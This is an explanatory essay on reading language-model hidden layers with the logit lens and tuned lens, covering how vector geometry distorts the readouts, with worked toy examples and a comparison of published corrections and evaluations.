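# Reading a language model's hidden layers as words: how the geometry of its vectors distorts the result

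## How a hidden layer is read as words

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that pass their input through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and produce a prediction only after the last one. Each layer passes long lists of numbers to the next. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what such networks compute, can turn these numbers into words with little computation by applying the model's final step, which converts numbers into words, at an earlier layer. This produces a ranked list of words for any layer, which readers may take to be what the model is about to output.

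How far the list of words can be trusted depends partly on the geometry of the vectors. Vectors inside a transformer tend to point in similar directions, a few of their coordinates are very large, and their length changes from layer to layer. Each of these properties can change which words rank highest or the model's apparent confidence in them.

### From text to a prediction

A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The open model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). The largest version of GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model on which much of this work began, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and represents each one internally as a vector of 1,600 numbers.

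The model looks up a starting vector for each input token in an embedding table and then revises it layer by layer. A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward network then transforms whatever has arrived at each position. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes an update of the same size, and the model adds it on. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the vector at one position after layer $\ell$ as

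$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + f_\ell$$

where $a_\ell$ is the attention update and $f_\ell$ the feed-forward update. This vector is the hidden state. If one applies the rule all the way down, the hidden state turns out to be the starting vector plus every update that any layer has added so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call it the residual stream and compare it to a communication channel. It does no processing of its own; layers exchange information by adding to it and by taking linear functions of it as their input. Whatever an early layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer adds something that cancels it.

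In the usual design each layer rescales the copy of the hidden state that it takes as input, but nothing rescales the running sum itself, so the sum can grow as updates pile up. The model rescales it only after the last layer, in the final normalisation. Many recent models use RMSNorm for this, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed as a cheaper replacement for the older LayerNorm. RMSNorm divides every coordinate by the root mean square of the whole vector and multiplies it by a learned weight $g_i$, the gain:

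$$\text{norm}(h)_i = \frac{h_i}{\text{RMS}(h)}\, g_i, \qquad \text{RMS}(h) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} h_j^2}$$

Here $d$ is the number of coordinates. LayerNorm first subtracts the mean of the coordinates, then divides by their standard deviation, and usually adds a learned bias after the gain.

Both versions discard the hidden state's length and keep only its direction. If a hidden state becomes ten times longer, its root mean square also grows tenfold, so the quotient doesn't change. Zhang and Sennrich prove this for RMSNorm. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) shows geometrically that the output of RMSNorm always lies on one fixed ellipsoid, whose shape depends only on the gain.

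LayerNorm subtracts the mean of each vector's own coordinates, but it doesn't subtract the average hidden state across many inputs. So a direction that all hidden states share will generally remain after LayerNorm, as it does after RMSNorm.

After normalising, the model multiplies by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row per token. The dot product of a token's row with the normalised state is that token's score, or logit. The softmax function then turns the logits $z$ into probabilities that sum to one:

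$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Only the gaps between logits matter here. Adding 5 to all of them changes nothing, while shrinking the gaps pushes the probabilities towards equality.

### The logit lens

Nothing in this procedure requires that the hidden state come from the last layer. The logit lens applies it, unchanged, to the state after an earlier layer $\ell$:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, \text{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

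A pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, introduced the method in a 2020 post about GPT-2. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) summarises the finding that the distributions from successive layers approached the model's final answer more or less steadily. This was striking because the method has no training and no free parameters, and it suggested that the model forms a rough prediction partway up and refines it in the remaining layers. The distribution that a readout attributes to an intermediate layer is called a latent prediction.

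Belrose and colleagues also write out what the method ignores. The last hidden state is $h_\ell$ plus the updates from all the layers still to come, so the model's actual prediction is

$$\text{softmax}\Big(W_U\, \text{norm}\big(h_\ell + \text{remaining updates}\big)\Big)$$

and the logit lens sets the remaining updates to zero. It gives the answer that the model would produce if every later layer added nothing. A real model never runs in that condition, and ordinary training never pushes it to produce sensible output there.

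The method also assumes that layer 10, say, encodes "Paris" in the same coordinates as the last layer. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic state this assumption explicitly in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). The assumption is plausible because early and late updates reach $W_U$ as a single sum, but this additive design doesn't guarantee it. A model could store "Paris" along one direction at layer 10, then translate that at layer 30 into the direction that gives "Paris" a high logit. The final output would be correct, but the logit lens at layer 10 would show something unrelated. Belrose and colleagues use the term representational drift for such changes in how the same content is encoded from layer to layer.

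Lincroft and colleagues apply the logit lens to the hidden state at the token "Tower" after layer 20, and "France" ranks first and "Paris" third. They then copy that state into the same layer of a second run, where the model is completing "The Colosseum is in the city of". The model answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", so the state was enough to produce "Paris" even though the logit lens ranked "France" higher. This is only one demonstration, but it fits their caution that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks highest at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked token.

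Because each attention or feed-forward update has the same number of dimensions as the hidden state, researchers also apply the readout to a single update to see which tokens it promotes, as Rai and colleagues describe. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count characters, takes readings at two points within a layer, before attention and before the feed-forward part, and applies the model's own LayerNorm or RMSNorm to any vector that has not already been through it.

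*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines the logit lens as $W_U h_\ell$, without the normalisation. This omission affects a ranked list of words less than it might seem to. Elhage and colleagues note that normalisation can be folded into the neighbouring weights, apart from a scaling factor that varies with the input. With RMSNorm, once the gain is folded into $W_U$, this factor multiplies every logit by the same positive number, so it doesn't change their order. It can change the probabilities a great deal, so normalisation is necessary when using the logit lens to measure confidence as well as to find the top words.

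### Reading by the nearest token

A method related to the logit lens finds the token whose vector is closest to the hidden state, without computing a prediction. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021), Lester and colleagues applied it to "soft prompts" instead of hidden states. Soft prompts are learned vectors placed before the model's input in place of words. For each one, they listed the nearest vocabulary vectors by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The top five neighbours formed tight clusters of meaning, while the neighbours of random vectors from the same space did not. *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference* (2024) compares GPT-2's hidden state at each layer with the embedding of the most likely next token, and finds that their cosine similarity rises as the state moves through the layers.

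Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) point out in *LatentLens* that the logit lens and nearest-token reading follow the same steps. Both take a reference vector for every token, score the hidden state against each one, and list the tokens with the highest scores. The logit lens uses the dot product with the rows of $W_U$, while nearest-token reading usually uses cosine similarity with the rows of the input embedding table.

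The choice of score matters because a dot product contains lengths:

$$h \cdot r = \|h\|\,\|r\|\cos\theta$$

For a given hidden state, $\|h\|$ is the same for every token, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The length of the token's row, $\|r\|$, does affect it, because a longer row gives a score further from zero at the same angle. The dot product uses the same arithmetic as the model, so it keeps any advantage that training has given to tokens with long rows. Cosine similarity discards that advantage because it divides out both lengths.

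The result also depends on which table the vector is compared with. GPT-2 uses one table for both input and output, but many models have separate ones, and in those models a vector can be close to a word's input vector without predicting that word. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a transformer that has no layers. It multiplies the input vector directly by $W_U$, so the best it can do is learn which token tends to follow which. The input vector for "Barack" should then give a high logit to "Obama", while a search for the nearest token in the input table would return "Barack".

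### Three irregularities in the vectors

Vectors are isotropic if they spread evenly over all directions and anisotropic if they crowd towards some of them. Ethayarajh's *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) measures anisotropy as the average cosine similarity between the representations of randomly chosen words, which is close to 0 for isotropic vectors and close to 1 when they all point nearly the same way. *IsoScore* (2021) warns that this average depends heavily on the mean of the vectors, and that subtracting the mean brings it towards zero even if the vectors spread unevenly around that mean. A high value therefore mainly indicates that the vectors share an offset.

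An outlier dimension is a coordinate whose values are far larger than the others for most inputs. Cosine similarity is a sum with one contribution per coordinate, and *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) calls the few coordinates that dominate this sum "rogue dimensions". The term "massive activation" is narrower and means an extremely large value in a few coordinates at only a few token positions, often the first one in the text.

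The norm of a vector is its length. The hidden state is a running sum, so its norm depends on the layer, and the same update changes a short state proportionally more than a long one. Final normalisation removes differences in overall length before the readout, but it cannot correct the proportions of a sum that is still missing the updates from later layers.

### A worked example in four coordinates

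A model with four coordinates and three tokens is enough to see what each irregularity does. Let the rows of $W_U$ be

- "the" = (2, 0, 0, 0)
- "Paris" = (0, 1, 0, 0)
- "Rome" = (0, 0, 1, 0)

and let the final normalisation be RMSNorm with no gain. The row for "the" is twice as long as the others, and every row has a zero in the fourth coordinate, so nothing stored there can contribute to a logit directly.

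Suppose an intermediate layer holds the state (1, 3, 0, 0). Its root mean square is $\sqrt{(1 + 9 + 0 + 0)/4} = \sqrt{2.5} \approx 1.58$, and dividing by that gives (0.63, 1.90, 0, 0). The logits are 2 × 0.63 = 1.26 for "the", 1.90 for "Paris" and 0 for "Rome". Their exponentials are 3.54, 6.67 and 1, which sum to 11.21, so the probability of "Paris" is 6.67 / 11.21, or about 0.60. The same arithmetic gives the other rows of the table.

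| Hidden state | RMS | Logits: the, Paris, Rome | Probabilities: the, Paris, Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3, 0, 0) | 1.58 | 1.26, 1.90, 0 | 0.316, 0.595, 0.089 |
| (4, 3, 0, 0), after adding (3, 0, 0, 0) | 2.50 | 3.20, 1.20, 0 | 0.850, 0.115, 0.035 |
| (1, 3, 0, 100), after adding 100 in the fourth coordinate | 50.02 | 0.04, 0.06, 0 | 0.335, 0.342, 0.322 |
| (10, 30, 0, 0), after multiplying by ten | 15.81 | 1.26, 1.90, 0 | 0.316, 0.595, 0.089 |

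The second row illustrates anisotropy if we assume that every state at this layer contains the offset (3, 0, 0, 0), whatever the text is about. A state that would have favoured "Rome", (1, 0, 3, 0), becomes (4, 0, 3, 0), and the cosine similarity between the "Paris" and "Rome" states rises from 0.10 to 0.64. The logit lens now returns "the" for both, with a probability of about 0.85. The two states still differ in their second-ranked word, which is "Paris" for one and "Rome" for the other. Switching to LayerNorm does not help, because the offset still raises the probability of "the" from 0.15 to 0.84. Cosine similarity also ranks "the" above "Paris", by 0.80 to 0.60. With a smaller offset, which gives the state (2, 3, 0, 0), the dot product favours "the" by 4 to 3, but cosine similarity favours "Paris" by 0.83 to 0.55 because it ignores the greater length of the row for "the".

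The numbers aren't enough to show whether "the" is the wrong answer, because that depends on what later layers do with the offset. If they cancel it before the final step, the model will output "Paris" and the early readout was misleading. If they leave it in place and add nothing else that changes the outcome, the model will output "the", and a correction that removed the offset would be misleading.

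The outlier in the third row acts differently. It contributes nothing to any logit, but it raises the root mean square from 1.58 to about 50, so the division shrinks every other coordinate much more. "Paris" still comes first, but the probabilities are now nearly equal, and someone who looked only at them would conclude that the layer had no preference among the three words. A learned gain could not fix this by damping the fourth coordinate alone, because the gain is applied after the division. The order is also fragile now. If the row for "Rome" had an entry of just 0.1 in the fourth coordinate, its logit would be 0.20 and "Rome" would come first.

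As the last row shows, length alone has no effect if the readout includes the normalisation. Without it, the logits of the original state would be 2, 3 and 0, and "Paris" would get a probability of 0.71. For the state ten times as long, they would be 20, 30 and 0, and "Paris" would get more than 0.9999. A plot of unnormalised readouts could therefore show confidence rising through the layers when only the length was growing.

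A real model has thousands of coordinates and tens of thousands of tokens, so nobody can tell by inspection which of these cases applies, and researchers handle the problem in different ways. Belrose and colleagues train a correction called the tuned lens, which applies a learned affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a fixed offset) to each layer's state before the usual readout. Much current work, including *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, keeps the plain readout, on the view that it is good enough for following a few candidate answers through a model and adds nothing that the model does not already contain. Gurnee and colleagues use a correction based on causal effect, the Jacobian lens, which first multiplies the state by the average derivative of later final-layer states with respect to it, so that a direction counts towards the words it tends to make the model produce. Others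 stop reading states against the vocabulary. Krojer and colleagues, for example, compare hidden states with hidden states from known sentences. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) gives this approach some support by reporting directions that steer a model's output even though the logit lens cannot read them.

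## The view that plain readouts misreport predictions and need a trained correction

The case for a trained correction begins with models on which the logit lens barely works. In a May 2021 note added to *interpreting GPT*, the post that introduced the method, nostalgebraist describes trying the lens and a variant of it on models with 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters, including the open GPT-Neo family. The variant helped a great deal on some of them. A commenter on *Understand IOI in GPT-Neo*, a forum post about one of these models, called the plain method "basically useless" on that model because the top tokens at every layer before the last were extremely unlikely ones. The method worked only slightly better on larger GPT-Neo models.

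Belrose and colleagues built a general argument on such cases and added two more models, the multilingual BLOOM and the small OPT-125M. In more than half the layers of both, the logit lens often ranks the input token, the word the model has just read, first, so the list at those layers mostly reflects the input. For example, after "It was the best", such a readout would return "best", although a plausible next word is "of". This could happen if the starting vector still dominates the running sum and the model uses the same table for input and output, because that vector would then score highly against its own row in the table.

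The variant that nostalgebraist tried, the extended logit lens, keeps the model's last layer. It feeds the intermediate state straight into that layer and adds the resulting update $F_L(h_\ell)$ before the usual readout:

$$\text{softmax}\Big(W_U\,\text{norm}\big(h_\ell + F_L(h_\ell)\big)\Big)$$

A plain readout applies the model's own output step to a hidden layer, skipping only the layers in between. Belrose and colleagues found this partially successful. When they tried it on GPT-Neo-2.7B, using the abstract of the paper that introduced the transformer as input, the top tokens made no sense before layer 21.

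### Bias, and why it matters

Nobody would mistake a list of nonsense tokens for a prediction. A readout that looks sensible and is wrong in a systematic way is harder to catch, and Belrose and colleagues propose a measure for it. Let $q_\ell(v)$ be the probability that the readout at layer $\ell$ gives to token $v$, averaged over a large sample of text, and let $p(v)$ be the same average for the model's final output. The readout is unbiased if the two agree for every token, and its bias is the KL divergence between them:

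$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q_\ell) = \sum_v p(v)\,\log_2 \frac{p(v)}{q_\ell(v)}$$

For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the bias is around 4 to 5 bits at most layers, even with the last layer kept. A 4-bit bias means that the readout underrates the tokens the model favours by a factor of 16 on (geometric) average, and a 5-bit bias means a factor of 32. Belrose and colleagues also compared the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, which is 75 times larger, and found a bias of 0.0068 bits, or a factor of about 1.005. Measured in bits, the gap between the logit lens and its own model's output is therefore several hundred times the gap between the two Pythia models.

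Low bias is a weak requirement, though, because a readout that always returned the model's average output, regardless of the text, would have zero bias and still be useless.

High bias is more informative, because it undermines the way researchers often interpret the logit lens, which is to treat the readouts from successive layers as a belief that the model revises as it processes more evidence. A rational belief can't change in a predictable direction. Someone who gives rain a 10% chance today, and expects on average to give it 40% tomorrow, should already say 40%. Belrose and colleagues illustrate this with a bet. Suppose that the layer-10 readout gives "the" a probability of 1% on average and the final output gives it 4%. A gambler could use the layer-10 probability to buy tickets for one cent, each paying a dollar if the next token is "the". If the final output is right on average, each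 ticket is worth four cents, and the gambler profits without looking at the text.

This matters only if the layers are revising a prediction, and there is some evidence that they are. Belrose and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each layer's update in Pythia 6.9B and the gradient of the loss, the direction in which the model's error grows fastest. At every layer it was negative at least 95% of the time, so the updates tend to push the state towards a better prediction. The similarities were small, never exceeding 0.05 in size, but virtually all of them were below −0.0006, compared with only about 5% of similarities with random vectors. Deleting any single layer except the first also did very little damage.

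The network itself could still make biased predictions in its early layers and correct them later, in which case a faithful readout would be biased too. The betting argument shows that the logit lens doesn't record rational updating, but we need further evidence to tell whether the bias comes from the readout or the network.

### Deriving the tuned lens

The logit lens sets $R_\ell$, the sum of the remaining updates, to zero. Nothing in training makes $R_\ell$ average to zero over many texts, so zero may be a poor estimate. If the average is far from zero, it is always part of what the final normalisation and $W_U$ receive in normal operation. The model may come to rely on it as a fixed offset, which the logit lens removes.

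The simplest repair replaces the zero with a constant vector $b_\ell$, learned separately for each layer:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

In the four-coordinate model used earlier, the state (4, 3, 0, 0) gave "the" a probability of 0.85. If later layers always subtract 3 from the first coordinate, then adding $b_\ell$ = (−3, 0, 0, 0) gives the state (1, 3, 0, 0), and "Paris" becomes the most likely word, with a probability of 0.60.

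A constant can't fix representational drift, because it adds the same thing to every state. Suppose that the layer stores evidence for "Paris" in the fourth coordinate, and later layers move it to the second. The plain readout of the state (1, 0, 0, 3) then gives "the" a probability of 0.64, and "Paris" and "Rome" 0.18 each. Adding 3 to the second coordinate would repair this readout, but it would also promote "Paris" on unrelated texts. A matrix that moves the fourth coordinate's value to the second turns this state into (1, 3, 0, 0) without promoting "Paris" on those texts.

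Real models do seem to drift in this way. Belrose and colleagues compared the covariance matrices of hidden states, which record how the coordinates vary together, across the layers of Pythia 12B. The further apart two layers were, the less alike their matrices were, even after the researchers removed two outlier dimensions that otherwise dominated the comparison. The last layer often differed sharply from the ones before it, which is a problem for a method that treats every layer as if it were the last.

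The tuned lens combines both repairs, with a matrix $A_\ell$ and an offset $b_\ell$ for each layer:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The pair $(A_\ell, b_\ell)$ is the layer's translator. Predicting the missing updates leads to the same formula. If we approximate them with an affine function, $R_\ell \approx B h_\ell + b_\ell$, then adding $h_\ell$ gives $(I + B)h_\ell + b_\ell$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. This is a translator with $A_\ell = I + B$. So the matrix that translates between coordinate systems can also add any part of the later updates that is predictable from the current state, and we can't separate these two effects from the formula alone.

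### Training

Training leaves the model itself frozen and adjusts only the translators, to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[D_{KL}\big(p_{\text{final}}\,\|\,\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell)\big)\Big]$$

where $p_{\text{final}}$ is the model's full output distribution at the same position. With the divergence in this direction, the loss is largest when the readout gives little probability to tokens that the model considers likely.

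The translator is trained to match the model's own output rather than the actual next word. Belrose and colleagues chose this target because a translator trained on the actual next word could pick up facts in the hidden state that the model never uses. But Barez and colleagues point out that a translator trained to imitate the final output may hide the intermediate steps that led to it.

Each translator starts as the identity, so before training, the tuned lens is exactly the logit lens. Belrose and colleagues then run 250 steps of stochastic gradient descent with Nesterov momentum and a learning rate that falls linearly from 1.0 (0.25 when they keep the last layer). Each step uses 262,144 tokens, or about 65 million in total. Where possible, they take the text from the validation set of the model's own pretraining data and keep a separate part for evaluation. Training a full set of translators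 takes under an hour on a machine with eight A40 GPUs.

They also tried learning a new unembedding matrix for every layer, which is closer to how researchers traditionally probe networks. This took considerably more training steps and larger batches, and often produced worse predictions. The matrices are also much larger than translators. For the largest GPT-2, each has 50,257 × 1,600, or about 80 million, numbers, while a translator has about 2.6 million.

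### Perplexity and transfer

Perplexity measures how well a distribution predicts real text. A perplexity of 20 means the prediction is as uncertain as an even choice among 20 tokens. Belrose and colleagues evaluated both lenses on 16.4 million tokens per model, covering the GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT, BLOOM and Pythia families and GPT-NeoX-20B. The tuned lens had lower perplexity in every case and much lower bias. Its perplexity curves also varied less between separately trained models. On BLOOM 560M it beat the logit lens both with and without the last layer, so keeping that layer and training a translator are separate improvements that can be used together.

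Measuring perplexity answers the objection about bias, since a readout that ignored the text would score badly. It can't show that the layer contained the prediction, because a map trained to imitate the final output should lower perplexity almost by construction. A more telling test is whether the tuned lens's readouts correlate with something it was never trained to match. Belrose and colleagues defined an example's prediction depth as the layer after which the top answer stops changing, and correlated it with how late in training Pythia 12B's answer to the same example stopped changing. With the tuned lens, the correlation was positive on all 11 tasks. It was higher than with the logit lens on eight of them and lower on MNLI, RTE and WinoGrande. On QQP, a task of judging whether two questions mean the same thing, the correlation was −0.34 with the logit lens and 0.59 with the tuned lens.

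The tuned lens also made it possible to test an earlier result on more models. Researchers using the logit lens had found that when a prompt contains worked examples with wrong answers, intermediate layers often give better answers than the last layer. They couldn't check this on BLOOM or GPT-Neo, where the logit lens worked too poorly. Belrose and colleagues found the same pattern in both families. They also ran intervention experiments to test whether the tuned lens relies on the same features as the model, and used the tuned lens to detect prompt injections, which are malicious instructions in a model's input.

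If a translator captures something general about how a model encodes predictions, it should also work at layers near the one it was trained on. Belrose and colleagues tested this by applying each translator for Pythia 12B at other layers. The loss rose only modestly at nearby layers, and the more alike two layers' covariance matrices were, the less it rose (a rank correlation of −0.78). This fits the idea that the translators correct drift.

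Translators trained on one model can also work on a fine-tuned version of it. Belrose and colleagues trained a set on LLaMA 13B and applied it, with no further training, to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA. On general web text, the translators' predictions diverged from Vicuna's final output by at most 0.3 bits per byte more than those of translators trained on Vicuna itself. On a set of assistant conversations, there was no significant difference. A lens trained on a base model may therefore not need to be replaced after every round of fine-tuning, although one pair of models is weak evidence for a general rule.

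### Simpler corrections

At almost the same time, Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, arrived at a similar method. They wanted a more accurate way to read intermediate states, and they also used it to save computation by stopping the model early. For any two layers, they fitted a matrix by least squares that maps the hidden state at the earlier one to the state at the later one:

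$$\min_A \sum \big\|A h_\ell - h_{\ell'}\big\|^2$$

There is no offset and no reference to the vocabulary. They fitted it on 9,000 Wikipedia sentences, with one random position from each.

The simpler recipe still produced large gains. At every layer of the 48-layer GPT-2 up to the 44th, the corrected readout's top token matched the model's final prediction more often than the plain readout's did, by more than 20 percentage points. In early layers, the match rate was between 28% and 45%. For BERT, a model that fills in masked words, the share of top-five tokens that fitted the sentence grammatically, judged by hand, rose from 52.8% to 85.4%. The maps also still worked when the kind of text changed. Swapping maps fitted on Wikipedia with maps fitted on news sentences changed the match rate by about 1% or less for BERT and lowered it by 5.5% to 8% for GPT-2.

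This regression method doesn't use the output distribution during fitting, so its success is independent support for the claim that much of the difference between layers is linear. Yom Din and colleagues note that it needs far less computation than the tuned lens, but they didn't compare the accuracy of the two.

Others have cut the number of parameters. *Normalized Narrow Jump To Conclusions* (2024) squeezes the map through a bottleneck with 1% as many coordinates as the hidden state. Nadaf goes further and uses a diagonal correction, which multiplies each coordinate by its own factor and adds its own offset:

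$$T_\ell(h) = (1 + \delta_\ell)\odot h + b_\ell$$

Here $\odot$ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate. The table gives the size of each correction for a model with 1,600 coordinates, like the largest GPT-2.

| Correction | What it learns | Numbers per layer | What it tries to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belrose and colleagues | full matrix and offset | 2,561,600 | final probabilities |
| Yom Din and colleagues | full matrix | 2,560,000 | a later hidden state |
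| *Normalized Narrow Jump To Conclusions* | two thin matrices | 51,200 | a later hidden state |
| Nadaf | scale and offset per coordinate | 3,200 | the last hidden state |

Nadaf kept the correction small, with only about 8,000 training examples, so that it could repair distortions of scale and offset without learning the task. The correction reduced the squared distance to the last hidden state by an average of 2.8% for Gemma-2, 10.8% for Llama-3.1 and 24.9% for Mistral. Nadaf takes the low figure for Gemma-2 to mean that its intermediate states are already almost in the final layer's coordinates. That doesn't follow, because a diagonal map can't move information from one coordinate to another. It would barely improve a state whose coordinates needed mixing, such as (1, 0, 0, 3) above, however wrong the plain readout was.

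The squared-error target also has a weakness, which is that it penalizes errors of the same size equally, whether or not they change the prediction. Take the earlier toy state (1, 3, 0, 100), whose fourth coordinate affects no logit directly. If the correction gives 101 for that coordinate, "Paris" still ranks first, but if it gives 2 for the second coordinate, "Paris" ties with "the". Squared error treats these two mistakes the same, while the KL loss mainly penalizes the second. Nadaf's results suggest that this matters in practice. The layers that needed the largest corrections tended to become less readable afterwards (r = −0.48), and Nadaf attributes this to a loss that mostly rewards matching the directions of greatest variance, which contain little information about the answer. A null result from this diagonal version is therefore weaker evidence than one from a full tuned lens.

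### What later studies found

Researchers still train tuned lenses for new models, and several have checked whether the correction works as its inventors claimed. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) compared the average probability of each vocabulary token at intermediate layers of Pythia 6.9B with its average at the last layer. The tuned lens matched the final averages, while the logit lens gave frequent tokens far too little probability in early layers. Pythia 6.9B therefore shows the same bias as GPT-Neo, even though the logit lens works reasonably well in its later layers.

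At the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, more than 75% of the tuned lens's top words are among the ten most frequent tokens, compared with about a third for the model's final output. The logit lens mostly ranks rare tokens first. Both lists look uninformative, but the tuned lens's list is what a calibrated guess from very little context should look like. If every distribution is close to the overall word frequencies, a word like "the" will rank first almost everywhere, even though its average probability is correct.

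Gupta and colleagues worried that the training loss might favour frequent words, so they cut the contribution of "the" to the loss by a factor of 1,000 and retrained the translators. "The" was still the second most common top word in early layers. This is decent evidence against the simplest version of the worry, although they reduced the weight of only one token.

A translator with millions of parameters could also be flexible enough to produce any prediction from any state. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) includes a control for this. It gives models sequences from hidden Markov models, simple random processes whose correct next-token probabilities can be calculated. For Qwen 3.5 9B, lenses trained on shuffled or random targets diverged strongly from the correct probabilities at every layer. So the translator isn't flexible enough to produce the right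 answer without a real training signal.

The correction's benefit depends heavily on the model. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that at layer 27 of a Qwen model, the logit lens scored 0.002 on geography questions and a tuned lens scored 0.576, so the near-total failure came from the readout. At layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, the tuned lens raised the score from 0.260 to 0.698. The Gemma result is another reason to doubt that Gemma-2's intermediate states need almost no correction, though Nadaf tested the larger 9B model. The tuned lens didn't repair Gemma's final layer.

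The method needs more care outside ordinary text. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) applies it to protein sequence models, using up to three times as many training steps for the larger ones and training only on masked positions, where the model fills in missing pieces. Krojer and colleagues had little success with image positions in vision-language models. Averaged over layers, the share of interpretable readouts rose from 7.1% to 8.9% for one pairing of language model and image encoder, and fell for the other three. In one of those three, the translators helped in early layers but lowered the share by 31 to 44 percentage points in layers 24 to 31. Krojer and colleagues trained on about 1.15 million image tokens, far fewer than the 65 million used in the original method. The final output may also be a poor target at image positions, since developers don't usually train such models to predict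 anything there.

On other questions the two lenses lead to the same conclusion. Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, finds with both that GPT-2 Small's top-word accuracy rises 1 to 2 percentage points per layer early on and 5 to 6 points in layers 7 to 9. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which asks when an open model can stand in for a closed one, replaces the logit lens with a tuned lens on 100 held-out prompts and finds no sign that the choice had a significant effect, although this check used only one random seed and a few layers. Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, use a tuned lens to look for the unstated middle step in questions such as "Who is the mother of the spouse of Hailey Bieber?", but as a second method alongside classifiers trained for the purpose.

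## The view that the plain readout is good enough where it is used

The case for keeping the plain logit lens depends only on whether it works for the questions its users ask. It doesn't have to work on every model or at every layer, and the failures on BLOOM and GPT-Neo show that it doesn't. Users' questions are often narrower than "what does this layer predict?" A researcher may want to know whether "Paris" is gaining on "Rome", which attention heads push towards the answer, or where in the model a right answer turns into a wrong one.

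### Why layers share coordinates

In a comment on the forum LessWrong, Krapu asked why the logit lens works. If "dog" is associated with coordinate 12 at one layer, there is no obvious reason for the next layer to use the same coordinate, and the lens would fail if a layer shuffled its coordinates. nostalgebraist replied that the model has residual connections.

The reasoning behind that reply is roughly that a transformer layer keeps the coordinates by default and has to use some of its capacity to change them. In a network without residual connections, each layer replaces its input, so it could reorder the coordinates without extra computation as long as the next layer learned its weights in the new order. A transformer layer can only add to its input. If the four-coordinate model used earlier stores evidence for "Paris" in the fourth coordinate, as in (1, 0, 0, 3), a layer has to add (0,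 3, 0, −3) to move it to the second, and it has to compute the right update for every state. If the layer adds nothing, the evidence stays in the fourth coordinate.

The output step also pulls layers towards the same coordinates. Any layer can raise the final logit of "Paris" by adding a vector along the "Paris" row of $W_U$, without further processing by later layers. This pull should be weaker in early layers, because much of what they add serves as input to later layers.

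A research note, *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, warns against concluding too much from this. The updates are additive, which is a weaker property than being linear. If an early layer adds a vector $v$, then $v$ stays in the sum, but later layers also respond to it, and their response to $h + v$ is generally not their response to $h$ plus their response to $v$. According to the note, treating changes as additive does seem to work in some cases, perhaps because of which functions are easy to learn with residual connections. Residual connections therefore make shared coordinates likely, but one has to measure how closely a given model keeps to them.

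### Interim hypotheses

In *VISIT*, Katz and Belinkov (2023) built a tool that draws GPT-2's processing of a prompt as a graph labelled with words. They knew about the trained corrections but kept the plain lens, partly because they wanted to see the model's "interim hypotheses" rather than match its final output more closely.

To see the difference, suppose that a layer holds (1, 0, 3, 0), which the plain readout gives as "Rome", and that on texts of this kind later layers usually change the answer to "Paris". A translator trained to match the final output will learn to read this state as "Paris". That is a good forecast, but it hides the fact that "Rome" came first, which is what Katz and Belinkov would want to know. (Such a translator doesn't always hide earlier answers, as the tuned-lens results on BLOOM and GPT-Neo showed.)

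I think this argument is right about the target, but it depends on the layers sharing coordinates. "Rome" is an interim hypothesis only if that direction already stands for "Rome" at that layer. If the layer uses the third coordinate for something else, the plain readout shows a hypothesis that the model never formed. Barez and colleagues also note that both lenses are correlational, so neither can show that a word plays any causal role.

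Steering experiments partly test this view. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* takes the average difference in hidden states between prompts with a chosen answer and other prompts, adds it at one layer, and measures how much more likely the chosen answer becomes. It repeats this at each of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers and checks whether the layer with the highest readout accuracy is also the best for steering. Each percentage below is the effect at the layer a lens picks, as a share of the effect at the best layer.

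| Type of prompt | Prompts with the chosen answer | Best layer | Plain lens picks | Tuned lens picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 74 | 23 | 23 (100%) | 25 (−2%) |
| Geography | 56 | 22 | 25 (0.1%) | 22 (100%) |
| Sequences | 10 | 24 | 24 (100%) | 21 (47%) |
| Word changes | 4 | 23 | 24 (99.7%) | 22 (88%) |
| Analogies | 3 | 24 | 24 (100%) | 21 (8%) |

The plain lens does better on four of the five sets. The proposed explanation is that the added vector stays in the running sum and reaches $W_U$ without passing through any translator, so the plain readout measures its direct effect. But three of those four sets have ten or fewer prompts with the chosen answer, and each lens does better on one of the two larger sets.

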